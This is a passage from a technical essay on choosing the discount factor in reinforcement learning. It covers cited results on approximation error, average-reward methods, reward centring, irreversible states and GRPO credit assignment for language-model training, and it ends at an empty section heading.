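Tetris gave an early example. A line removed late in the game counts as much as one removed early, so the task's own discount factor is 1. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer trained players by approximate value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update but approximates the values with a simple formula. Players trained with γ between 0.84 and 0.88 removed a little over 20,000 lines per game on average, compared with about 4,000 at γ = 1. Removing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, so games with 20,000 lines removed lasted about 50,000 pieces, although the effective horizon at γ = 0.86 is only about seven pieces.

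To explain this, Petrik and Scherrer bound the loss from training with a discount factor γ below the task's own, here written γₑ. If no reward is negative or larger than R,

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1−γ)(1−γₑ)) + 2γεR / (1−γ)³

The left-hand term is the loss from pursuing the wrong objective, and it shrinks to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The right-hand term is the loss from approximation, and it grows with γ. ε is the error in a single update as a fraction of R/(1−γ), the largest possible value. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the size of that error, another from errors building up over updates, and the last from a policy that acts on the wrong values at every step.

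The paper's example uses γₑ = 0.9, R = 10 and ε = 0.01. Training at γ = 0.9 gives an error bound of 180, all of it from approximation. The bound is lowest at γ = 0.77, where it totals about 69, with about 57 from the shorter horizon and 13 from approximation. Some γ below γₑ gives a lower bound whenever ε exceeds (1−γₑ)²/(2(1+2γₑ)). For γₑ = 0.99 that threshold is less than 0.002 per cent, so on this analysis almost any approximation error would justify a shorter horizon.

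Petrik and Scherrer acknowledge that this conclusion is too simple. Values in the example lie between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100, and a bound of 180 is uninformative. They prove that for any fixed task, the true loss from approximation grows no faster than 1/(1−γ), rather than its cube, so lowering γ may not remove enough error to make up for changing the objective.

They therefore offer a second explanation, based on how rarely rewards arrive. A Tetris player earns a reward only every few pieces, but the value estimate can be wrong at every piece, so lowering γ should remove more error than reward. The argument is plausible, but their formula gives it weak numerical support. With a task discount factor of 0.99, the formula predicts a gain from lowering γ by 0.1 or more only when approximation loses at least 40 lines of discounted value. Removing a line every 2.5 pieces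 forever has a discounted value of about 40 lines. So the formula predicts an improvement from a reduction this large only when approximation loses nearly all the available value, and it doesn't account for a fivefold gain.

### What the critic has to represent

Zhang and colleagues investigated why a shorter horizon often trains better in modern networks. On all six of their simulated robots, the highest undiscounted reward, averaged over 30 runs, came with a critic discount below 1, and γ = 1 usually hurt performance.

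Noise seemed the most likely reason that γ = 1 did worse, because PPO's critic in these experiments learned almost entirely from whole returns. Replacing those returns with one-step targets, in which only the next state is random, helped at γ = 1 on four of the six robots, so noise was part of the problem. But even with one-step targets, a γ below 1 still did better than 1.

To reduce the noise further, Zhang and colleagues then reset the simulator at each state, tried extra actions, and averaged the resulting targets. If the critic's estimates were exact, the extra samples could only help. At γ = 0.99 they did roughly no harm. At γ = 1, adding any of them caused a significant drop in performance on four of the six robots. The critic had never trained on the states these extra actions led to, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it generalises worse at γ = 1, perhaps because the network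 has more trouble finding useful features. But errors also build up more at γ = 1, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

Another of their experiments comes closer to doing so by dropping discounting and training the critic to predict the sum of the next H rewards. Reducing H then shortens the horizon without scaling down the noise in each target. When the network learned predictions only up to H steps, the best H was usually below 1,024, the setting that covers a whole episode. When the network always had to learn all 1,024 predictions and the agent used only the one for H steps, 1,024 was almost always among the best choices. A shorter horizon therefore helped mainly when the network didn't also have to represent the longer ones.

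Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in a calculation with no randomness in the targets. They described 100 states by 30 random features, gave some states nearly the same description, and computed the best linear fit to the true values. The relative error of the fit, averaged over 10,000 random draws, grew with γ. They don't claim that features always get harder to learn as γ rises.

### A lower discount factor as a penalty

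A regulariser is a penalty that keeps a model from fitting the accidents of its data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering γ in one-step value learning is exactly the same as adding a particular regulariser. The algebra is short. An algorithm with a discount factor γ changes V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). Multiplying this error by γₑ/γ gives

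(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − (γₑ/γ)V(s)

which can be rearranged as

[ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) ] − ((γₑ − γ)/γ) V(s)

The part in square brackets is the error for an algorithm that uses the task's own discount factor and slightly larger rewards. The remaining part pulls V(s) towards zero, in proportion to its size. A penalty of λV(s)² has the same effect if

λ = (γₑ − γ) / (2γ)

To undo the multiplication, the learning rate shrinks to γ/γₑ of its original value. With γₑ = 0.99, training at γ = 0.95 amounts to adding a penalty with λ of about 0.02 and increasing rewards by about 4 per cent. Training at γ = 0.8 raises λ to about 0.12.

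The penalty applies to each state in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so a state that the agent rarely visits gets little regularisation, though its estimate is probably the least reliable. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help most when the data cover the states evenly. They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks on a four-by-four grid, with γₑ = 0.99. Lowering γ made the value estimates more accurate when data were scarce, and it helped more when coverage was even.

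A lower γ also helped more when the process mixed slowly, meaning that the agent's starting state affected its later states for a long time. A short record then gives a poor picture of the whole task. But Amit and colleagues cite an earlier result by Sham Kakade that lowering γ distorts the average-reward objective more when mixing is slow. A lower γ may therefore change the goal most in the same tasks where it most steadies the estimates.

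For neural networks, Amit and colleagues trained TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience. They ran each setting 20 times and scored the final policies on total reward. At 200,000 steps, discount factors around 0.99 did best, and with fewer steps lower ones generally did better. Penalising the critic's weights, the standard form of regularisation, sometimes worked better than lowering γ and sometimes worse. They recommend searching for the best γ on each task because the results varied so much between robots.

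### Fewer policies to overfit to

Overfitting can also affect the choice of policy. Suppose an agent knows the rewards but estimates the transition probabilities from a few observations, then plans with the estimated model. Amit and colleagues credit Nan Jiang and co-workers with suggesting, in papers from 2015 and 2016, that such an agent can do better by planning with a low discount factor.

With γ = 0, the agent compares only immediate rewards. The workshop's owner runs the worn machine because 6 is more than −1, and being wrong about how machines wear out can't change that choice. With a higher γ, the choice also depends on the estimated probabilities, so a bad estimate can make a bad policy look best.

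Raising γ never reduces the number of policies that are optimal in at least one model. If a policy is optimal in one model at γ, it is also optimal at any higher discount factor γ′ in a modified model, where the next state follows the old transitions with probability γ/γ′ and otherwise comes from a fixed distribution that ignores the current state and action. At γ′, the old transitions carry a total weight of γ′ × γ/γ′ = γ, as before, and the fixed distribution adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the policy stays optimal. A higher γ therefore keeps all the old candidates and may add new ones, giving an agent with little data more ways to choose wrongly.

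Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, connect this trade-off to the structure of the task. They measure the loss against γ*, the threshold above which the optimal policy no longer changes (0.62 in the workshop). For γ below γ*, their bound is

loss ≤ κ · (γ* − γ)/(1 − γ*) · ( f(δ) + f(δ̂) ) + ε̂ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ*)

where κ is the largest difference in value between two states and ε̂ is the loss, measured at γ, from planning with the estimated model. The number δ measures how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state, counting only states where the policies for γ and γ* disagree. δ̂ does the same where the estimated model leads to a different policy from the true one. The function f(δ) = (δ/2)/(1 − γ*(1 − δ/2)) rises from 0, when actions have no influence on the next state, to 1, when they have as much as possible.

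If an agent's current action doesn't affect later states, the agent loses nothing by ignoring later rewards. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose later recommendations don't depend on its current ones. When actions do affect later states, the first product is zero at γ = γ* and can only add to the bound when γ < γ*. A shorter horizon then helps only if ε̂ falls fast enough as γ falls.

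They focus mainly on partial observability, where the agent can't see the full state. They generated 10,000 random tasks with ten states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. γ* tended to fall as the agent saw less. It was 0 when all ten states gave the same observation, because the agent could no longer adapt its actions to its state.

They also trained PPO to balance a pole on a cart, with discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, 0.98 did best. With moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.1), a shorter horizon could do better. With a standard deviation of 1, no agent learned the task. The experiment used ten agents per setting on one simple task, and the theory doesn't cover the task's continuous states. Sensor noise also makes values harder to learn, which may explain the result as much as a lower γ* does.

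### The price

A reward H steps away has a weight of γᴴ. To keep at least a fraction 1−ξ of its value, the designer needs

γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H)

To lose at most 1 per cent of a reward's value over 1,000 steps, the discount factor must be at least 0.99^(1/1,000), or about 0.99999. The effective horizon is then about 100,000 steps, a hundred times as long as the episode. If a 10 per cent loss is acceptable, the discount factor can be about 0.9999, and if a 50 per cent loss is acceptable, it can be 0.9993.

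An agent can do well without estimating the total reward correctly, as long as it ranks policies correctly. Tessler and Mannor give an example with two steps. Going left earns 0.5 on each step, and going right earns 0 on the first step and 2 on the second. Going right earns more in total, and its discounted return is also higher whenever 2γ exceeds 0.5 + 0.5γ, which holds for any γ above 1/3. If every step earns the same positive reward until the episode ends, as in pole balancing, and the outcome doesn't depend on chance, any γ above 0 ranks policies correctly, because a longer episode always has a higher discounted return.

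In other tasks the threshold may be very close to 1, especially if the agent can go round in circles. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states and an exit. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can leave, for another −1, or go back to the first state for a reward of γ. Every round trip loses 1 − γ, so an agent that never leaves has a total return of minus infinity. But its discounted return from the first state is −1, compared with −1 − γ for leaving, so discounting favours the endless loop for every γ below 1.

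Yin and colleagues conclude that raising γ can fail to close the gap, but one of the rewards in their example equals γ, so raising γ also changes the task. Each round trip loses less reward as the agent becomes more far-sighted. If the reward for going back is instead a fixed c, leaving is better once γ + γ² exceeds 1 + c. The threshold is a γ of about 0.966 for c = 0.9 and about 0.997 for c = 0.99. A high enough γ works in any one version of this task, as Blackwell's theorem suggests. But in practice, if the loop's loss is small enough, the threshold falls in the range where networks train badly.

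They also prove a bound on the gap between the two objectives. One of its terms is proportional to (1−γ) times the length of the longest possible episode times the largest value estimate, so it doesn't shrink however well the network learns. When an agent can circle forever, the longest episode is infinite, and so is the bound, which therefore doesn't limit the gap. Even with finite episodes, raising γ may not tighten the bound, because value estimates tend to grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ), which cancels the factor of 1−γ.

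### Changing the rewards instead

If a high γ is hard to train with and a low one distorts the goal, a designer can keep γ low and change the rewards to compensate. In episodes of limited length, dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ cancels the discount, so the discounted return on the new rewards equals the total return on the old ones. But at γ = 0.99, rewards late in a long episode would become enormous, which brings back the large values and noise that lowering γ was meant to remove.

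Reward tweaking, a method by Tessler and Mannor, learns substitute rewards for training with a discount. These rewards only have to rank whole trajectories correctly, and infinitely many reward functions do that. The program collects episodes, compares their total rewards, and trains a reward function so that the better episode of a pair also has the higher discounted return. The agent then learns from the substitute rewards alone. In general, these rewards must depend on the time step as well as the state, and the method can't work at γ = 0, where later rewards don't count. Tessler and Mannor report that the method improved total reward on Hopper for every discount factor up to and including 0.99, but did not fix the instability above that.

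Yin and colleagues use a more direct method, which sorts past episodes by total return, sorts the discounted returns separately, and matches the two lists by rank, so that the episode with the highest total return gets the highest discounted return. It also widens the differences among the better episodes, then spreads each episode's correction evenly over its rewards. In tests with five runs per setting, this clearly improved results at γ = 0.97 on a lunar-landing task and two simulated walking or hopping robots. With episodes of up to 8,000 steps, agents trained with the method at γ = 0.99 outperformed ordinary agents trained at 0.99 and, by the end of training, those trained at 0.999.

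This method has a drawback that the scores don't reflect. The current state and action no longer determine the reward, which now also depends on how the episode turns out later, so the critic has to average over the different rewards. Yin and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of assigning a value to the end of an episode, but in pole balancing, a value just above 1/(1−γ) makes failure worth more than carrying on. With such a value, one of their two algorithms learned to drop the pole within ten steps.

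### Adjusting the discount factor during training

The best γ depends on how much data the agent has, which suggests starting low and raising γ as the agent gathers more. Amit and colleagues trace such schedules to 1997 work by Prokhorov and Wunsch and note that OpenAI used a similar one in 2018 for agents that played a team video game. Vincent François-Lavet, Raphaël Fonteneau and Damien Ernst studied discount factors that change during the training of deep networks in 2015, and Lefebvre and Durand cite that study as a sign that even a naive scheme can have a large effect.

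Raising γ during training changes the critic's targets. With a steady reward of 1 per step, going from 0.99 to 0.995 raises the correct value from 100 to 200, so a critic that was accurate before the change now predicts half the correct value. Raising γ in small steps gives the critic time to learn the new values.

Meta-gradient methods, which Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver introduced in 2018, adjust γ during training. An inner loop trains the policy with the current γ, and an outer loop changes γ to improve the resulting policy's score on a fixed measure. The outer measure is essential because if γ were adjusted only to make the critic's predictions accurate, it would tend towards 0, since the next reward is usually the easiest thing to predict. Amit and colleagues describe the gains as significant. Tessler and Mannor object that the outer measure is itself a discounted return,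 with γ = 0.99, so the method can find a better way to pursue that return but doesn't correct the difference between it and total reward.

Lefebvre and Durand suggest letting γ vary from state to state, because a few states can push the threshold for the whole task close to 1. The agent could then look far ahead only where it needs to. But each later reward is then weighted by the product of the discount factors along the way, so if rewards are positive, an agent can raise its return by steering towards states with a high γ, even when those states give no extra reward.

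## Tasks that never end: discounted and average reward

The workshop's repair policy keeps the machine running forever, and many real tasks have no natural end either. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. The total reward in such tasks usually grows without limit, so designers discount later rewards. Naik and colleagues argue that discounting fails to define what the agent should maximise, at least when a network represents the policy. They recommend maximising the average reward per step over the long run instead.

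### When no policy is best from every state

A policy has a separate discounted value for each state. A policy is usually called optimal if its value from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. This comparison only partly orders the policies, because one policy can be better than another from some states and worse from others. If the agent can choose its action separately in each state, some policy is best from every state, as Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959. But a network usually can't represent that policy, and among the policies it can represent, there may be none that is best from every state.

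Suppose a task alternates between states A and B whatever the agent does, and the network can't tell them apart, so it must act the same way in both. Action x earns 2 in A and nothing in B. Action y earns nothing in A and 2.2 in B. At γ = 0.8 the values are:

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 5.56 | 4.44 | 1 |
| Always y | 4.89 | 6.11 | 1.1 |

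Neither policy is better from both states. Choosing at random doesn't help, because making x more likely raises the value from A and lowers the value from B.

The obvious reply is to maximise the discounted value from the agent's starting state. This gives each policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared. The objective J(θ) in the policy gradient theorem works this way. If the task starts in A, "always x" has the higher value, 5.56 against 4.89. The reply is mathematically sound. A discounted task with a fixed start is an optimisation problem whether or not a network represents the policy, so the paper's title is too strong.

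Naik and colleagues reject this objective because it gives too much weight to the early part of a long run, and the agent may never return to its starting state. In the example, "always x" earns less than "always y" over every two steps, and scores higher only because its first reward comes one step sooner. At γ = 0.8, the first 20 steps carry about 99 per cent of the weight, even if the agent runs for a million steps.

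How strong this answer is depends on what γ means. If γ is a real chance of survival, or the owner really prefers rewards sooner, the weight on the early steps is justified and "always x" is the right choice. If the designer discounts only to keep the sum finite or to make training easier, the objection holds, because nobody wanted the starting state to matter so much.

### Averaging over the states a policy visits

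Another way to get a single number is to weight each state by d(s), the share of time the policy spends there. Assume that these shares settle down to the same values wherever the agent starts. Write r(s) for the expected reward in state s under the policy, r̄ for the average reward, and J for the weighted average of the discounted values, Σ d(s)V(s). Substituting the Bellman equation for V(s) gives

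J = Σ d(s) r(s) + γ Σ d(s) Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

The first sum is r̄. In the second, the total weight on V(s′) is Σ d(s) P(s′ | s), which is the share of steps that lead into s′. Since the shares are steady, this equals d(s′), so the second term is γJ. Therefore J = r̄ + γJ, and

J = r̄ / (1 − γ)

In the example above, the values of "always x" average 1/0.2 = 5, and those of "always y" average 1.1/0.2 = 5.5. Changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same amount, so it can't change how the policies rank. A designer who weights discounted values this way is maximising average reward, whatever γ is.

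### Why Q-learning still depends on γ

An algorithm for discounted reward does not always maximise average reward. Naik and colleagues show this with a task that has one decision. From state 0, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a delayed reward of 2, and either way it eventually returns to state 0.

Suppose both loops take five steps, with the left loop giving a reward of 1 on the first step and the right loop giving a reward of 2 on the fifth. From state 0, going left forever is worth 1/(1 − γ⁵) and going right forever is worth 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵). Going right is worth more only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.84. Naik and colleagues describe the larger reward as arriving "after five time steps". If that means five full steps of delay, the condition for loops of equal length is 2γ⁵ > 1, and the threshold is about 0.87.

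With five-step loops, going right earns 0.4 per step and going left earns 0.2, so going right has the higher average reward at any γ. This ranking depends on the loops having similar lengths. If the left loop took only two steps, going left would earn 0.5 per step and be better.

At γ = 0.8, going left from state 0 is worth 1.49 and going right is worth 1.22, so Q-learning learns to go left. The identity still holds, since the values average 1 over the states of the left loop and 2 over those of the right loop. In the right loop, the value is lowest at state 0, where the reward is furthest away, and rises to 2.97 in the state just before the reward. The agent has a choice only at state 0, so Q-learning compares the loops there.

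Going left has the higher discounted value from every state, including the states of the right loop, which an agent that goes left never visits again. A policy can therefore have the highest discounted value from every state and still earn half as much reward per step. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021) explain in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* that maximising value in each state need not maximise average reward, because the weights d(s) change with the policy.

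### How close to 1 is close enough

A Blackwell optimal policy maximises average reward and stays optimal under discounting for every γ above some threshold. A designer could therefore aim for the best average reward by raising γ, but training becomes unstable near 1, and the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent can't know before it has seen them. If each loop takes n steps, the threshold is 0.5^(1/(n−1)), or about 0.986 for 50 steps and 0.9986 for 500.

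Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that researchers often confuse two thresholds. A Blackwell optimal policy may stay optimal from one value of γ upwards, while other policies tie with it at some higher value. In their example, the agent makes a single choice among three actions, and the rewards stop soon afterwards:

- Action 1 is worth 1 at every γ.
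- Action 2 is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2.
- Action 3 is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which reaches 1 at γ = 3/4 and is lower everywhere else.

Action 1 is optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards, but at exactly 3/4 action 3 is also optimal, so an algorithm could return it instead. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, which is 3/4 here. All three actions have an average reward of 0, because rewards earned in a finite time don't affect the long-run average. Blackwell optimality is a stricter criterion, and only action 1 meets it.

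They also prove that the best policy can switch back and forth between two candidates any number of times as γ rises. A policy that is best at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 therefore may not be Blackwell optimal.

Their main result is an upper limit on the Blackwell discount factor. Write all the transition probabilities and rewards as fractions with a common denominator m, and let R be the largest numerator among the rewards, ignoring signs. For a task with S states,

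γ_bw < 1 − 1 / ( 2 N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N )

where N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S · R · m^(2S) · 4^S. The proof starts from the fact that the difference in value between two policies is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The policies can change places only where the numerator is zero. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the numerator is also zero at γ = 1, and then use a known minimum distance between the zeros of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The last change of order must be at least that far below 1.

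The limit is far higher than necessary. If the destroyed machine counts as a third state, the workshop has S = 3, m = 2 and R = 12. The formula gives 1 minus about 1.6 × 10⁻³¹, while the true threshold is about 0.62. Ordinary computer arithmetic would round the formula's value to 1. The result matters mainly for theory, because it turns average-reward problems into discounted ones without assuming anything about how the states connect. It also gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the task's description.

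### Learning without a discount factor

Average-reward algorithms estimate two things. The gain is the average reward r̄. The bias, or differential value, is the expected sum of all future differences between the reward and the gain. It shows how much better or worse a state is than usual. Writing h(s) for the differential value, the Bellman equation becomes

h(s) = r(s) − r̄ + Σ P(s′ | s) h(s′)

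Under the workshop's repair policy, the machine is good on two mornings out of three, so the gain is ⅔ × 6 − ⅓ × 1, or about 3.67. The equation then gives h(good) − h(worn) = 4.67, which is the total advantage of starting with a good machine instead of a worn one. The equation still holds if we add the same constant to both values, but this doesn't affect the choice of action, which depends only on differences. A more serious problem is that, without the discount factor, repeated updates no longer shrink every error by a fixed fraction.

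Anton Schwartz introduced R-learning, an average-reward version of Q-learning, in 1993. Its target is r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′), where r̄ is a running estimate of the average reward. R-learning updates this estimate only when the agent takes the action it currently considers best (*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, 2026). RVI Q-learning, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar published in 2001, subtracts the value of a fixed reference state instead of r̄.

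Xu and colleagues compared deep versions of RVI Q-learning and R-learning on a simulated network of 8 sensors and 24 users, where the agent decided which sensors should send updates. Over 30 runs, RVI Q-learning's performance varied greatly with the choice of reference state, and an agent in a task this large may never visit that state. Their version of R-learning was more stable. It updated its estimate of the average reward after exploratory actions too, so it didn't waste that experience. The comparison covered only one engineering problem, and the more stable method was their own.

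Recent theory is more favorable to discounting than Naik and colleagues were. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, studied agents that estimate transition probabilities from a simulator and then plan with the estimates. To come within ε of the best average reward, a planner with a well-chosen discount factor needs a number of samples proportional to H/ε², where H is 1 plus the gap between the highest and lowest differential values. Up to a constant factor, no method that fixes its sampling plan in advance can do better in the worst case. Planning without discounting is also optimal by a related measure, which replaces H with D, the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the best route. This undiscounted method doesn't require knowing D beforehand. These results cover tasks with a finite table of states and a simulator that can start from any of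 them, so they don't settle how a network should learn from a single continuous run of experience.

Other researchers have tried to learn the whole distribution of outcomes instead of only the mean, which would help a designer who cares about risk. The sum of differences from the gain generally has no stable distribution, because its fluctuations keep growing over time. Rojas and Lee mainly learn the distribution of the reward per step instead (*A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Kaya, Pourghani and colleagues interpret their method in terms of a sum that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step (*Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). γ is then the probability that the sum continues, and errors shrink again as they do with discounting.

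### Subtracting the average from a discounted learner

An agent can keep γ and still gain much of the benefit of the average-reward approach. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, subtract an estimate of the average reward from every reward and then train as usual. They start from a decomposition that goes back to Blackwell:

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + h(s) + e(s)

where e(s) is an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The first term is the same in every state, so it plays no part in choosing actions, but an ordinary network still has to learn it. Centring the rewards removes it. For the workshop's repair policy, the values are:

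| γ | Ordinary values (good, worn) | Shared term | Centred values (good, worn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20, 15 | 18.3 | 1.67, −3.33 |
| 0.99 | 368.2, 363.5 | 366.7 | 1.56, −3.12 |

At γ = 0.99, a 2 per cent error is about 7 in the ordinary values, enough to hide the difference between the two states, but less than 0.1 in the centred values.

Naik and colleagues tested centring on a queue of jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8, where the agent accepts or rejects each job based on its worth and the number of free servers. Ordinary Q-learning got worse at high discount factors, but with centring, performance kept improving up to γ = 1 for a wide range of settings. For recently visited states, the values learned by ordinary Q-learning averaged about 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at 0.999, while the centred values averaged 0.42 and 0.51. The shared term should grow tenfold between those discount factors, so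 the ordinary agent had probably not finished learning it at 0.999. Centring also helped on small control problems, including two with neural networks.

Centring also makes it easier to change γ during training, because the agent can immediately recalculate the shared term from its estimate of r̄, and the centred values change very little.

The method needs a good estimate of the average reward. A running mean of observed rewards estimates the average for the policy that collected the data, which may differ from the policy the agent is learning about. In one test, the true average was 0.25 but the running mean settled near 0.5, and at γ = 0.99 that error shifts every value by 25. Updating the estimate with the same errors that train the value estimates mostly solved this problem.

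Centring also changes the goal in tasks that end. If an agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches an exit, the centred rewards are all 0, so leaving sooner no longer improves its return. In a continuing task, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change how policies rank by average reward.

Later work has applied centring to larger networks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games and found that it removed much but not all of the shared term. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) found that a centred agent trained on one continuing stream depended less on the choice of γ than an ordinary agent trained in episodes. Hisaki and Ono (2024) adapted soft actor-critic, the algorithm in that experiment, to maximise average reward directly. But designers have less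 reason to switch to that objective when they can fix much of the trouble near γ = 1 by subtracting one number.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Guarantees for average-reward algorithms usually cover only communicating tasks, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The workshop task isn't communicating, because a destroyed machine can't be restored. The best possible gain is 3.67 while the machine exists and 0 once it is destroyed.

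Average reward also has trouble ranking policies in such a task. A network that gives every action some probability will eventually run the worn machine to destruction, so its average reward is 0 whether it runs a worn machine every time or once in a million times. Discounted value distinguishes these policies, with values of about 18 for the careless one and 368 for the careful one when the machine starts out good and γ = 0.99. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that average reward can jump when the policy changes only slightly, which can make gradient-based methods inefficient. Average reward gives every policy a number, as Naik and colleagues wanted, but here the number is no use for training.

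Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by adding a reset. If someone picks up a fallen robot and the agent receives a penalty, the fall is reversible but still worth avoiding. The designer then has to decide where to apply the penalty, and *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* reports that this choice can affect performance significantly. When an objective depends on history, adding a record of the past to the state can turn a communicating task into one that isn't, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) show in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. They also design records that avoid this for one class of objectives.

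Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, address irreversible decisions directly. Their algorithm divides the task into regions where the agent can move freely, learns the best gain in each, and then decides whether to stay in a region or leave it. They prove that the algorithm finds the best gain from every starting state. They believe that it and two extensions are the first such algorithms that need almost no model of the task and don't reduce the problem to discounted ones.

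The algorithm does require knowing in advance which states each action can lead to, and it covers only finite tasks. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could learn these connections by exploring. In the workshop, however, the agent would have to destroy a machine to learn that running a worn one destroys it, so exploring would require a simulator or a spare machine.

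## Discounting when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

A language model's answers always end, so the total reward for an answer is finite and training doesn't need a discount factor. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers describe text generation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, which contains the whole history and so satisfies the Markov property. An action is the choice of the next token, from a vocabulary of about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The answer ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Usually the only reward comes then, for instance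 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Why most programs set γ to 1

If an answer has T tokens and earns a reward R at the end, the return from token t is γᵀ⁻ᵗR. When γ = 1, the return is R for every token. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models use γ = 1, and that researchers have rarely tried other values.

A discount factor of 0.99 per token, which suits many simulated robots, would be useless for language models. A reward 10,000 tokens away would have a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even for short answers, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would be worth only about 1/150 as much as a correct answer of 500. A model that was right 1 per cent of the time in 500 tokens would earn more discounted reward on average than one that was always right in 1,000.

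A single reward of 0 or 1 avoids the growing returns and noise that often make robots train badly at γ = 1, because the return never exceeds 1 and its variance never exceeds 1/4, however long the answer. Most current methods also score finished answers instead of bootstrapping, so errors in value estimates don't build up from token to token. But it is hard to tell from one reward at the end which of several thousand tokens made the answer right or wrong.

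### Credit for each token

With a critic, each token can get its own credit. At γ = 1, V(s) is the chance that the model will answer correctly given the text so far, and the one-step error for every token but the last is the change in that chance, V(s′) − V(s). Suppose the critic puts the chance at 0.5 at the start, 0.9 once the model has found the right method, and 0.3 after a slip in the arithmetic. The one-step errors are then +0.4 for finding the method and −0.6 for the slip. With generalised advantage estimation at λ = 0.95, the weights on the errors add up to the equivalent of only 20 tokens, so in a long answer the final reward reaches the early tokens almost entirely through the critic's estimates.

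Training a critic for a large language model takes a lot of computation, and the critic is not used once the model is deployed, so group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Every token in an answer receives the result as its credit. If two of four answers are correct, each token in the correct ones gets +0.5 and each token in the wrong ones gets −0.5, including tokens in correct steps before the mistake. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns these credits into +1 and −1.

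Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, work out how far group credit, before the division, is from the true advantage. For a token a in state s, the group method gives on average Q(s, a) − V(s₀), where s₀ is the question. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), so the bias is

V(s) − V(s₀)

Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.9, and the next token then lowers it to 0.7. The token's true advantage is −0.2, but its average group credit is +0.2, so training reinforces a mistake.

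These errors cancel in the average update when γ = 1. The bias depends on the state but not on the token chosen there, so every possible next token gets the same extra credit. The probabilities of those tokens must add up to 1, so pushing them all up equally has no effect. In symbols, with ψ(s, a) as before,

Σ π(a | s) ψ(s, a) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0

for any b(s). The bias therefore adds noise without changing the average direction.

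Hu and colleagues state that the average update becomes biased when γ is below 1, but this depends on where the program applies the discount. If the program compares undiscounted totals while the designer wants to maximise discounted return, the update follows the wrong objective. If the program discounts the score of each whole answer before comparing the answers, the average update is the gradient of the expected discounted score, because the cancellation works for any score of a whole answer.

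In GRPO, the extra credits don't cancel even at γ = 1. Like PPO, GRPO can update several times on one batch of answers, and it stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved too far. This clipping removes some tokens' contributions, so the remaining extra credits no longer sum to zero. Hu and colleagues prove that GRPO with clipping doesn't in general guarantee that each update improves the policy. If the algorithm treats the whole answer as one action, the question is the only state, so V(s) − V(s₀) is zero and the guarantee holds, unless the algorithm also divides by the spread of rewards.

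Critics have biases of their own. If a critic's values are off by at most ε, Hu and colleagues bound the average error in a token's credit by

ε(1 + γ − 2γλ)/(1 − γλ)

which approaches 2ε as γ approaches 1, for any λ below 1. A critic that misjudges the chance of success by up to 0.1 can therefore misjudge a token's credit by up to 0.2. The group method's bias can come close to 1, when the model has almost finished solving a question that it rarely solves. For single tokens, a good critic is much more accurate, but PPO's own guarantee of improvement assumes a perfect one.

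### Discounting as pressure towards shorter answers

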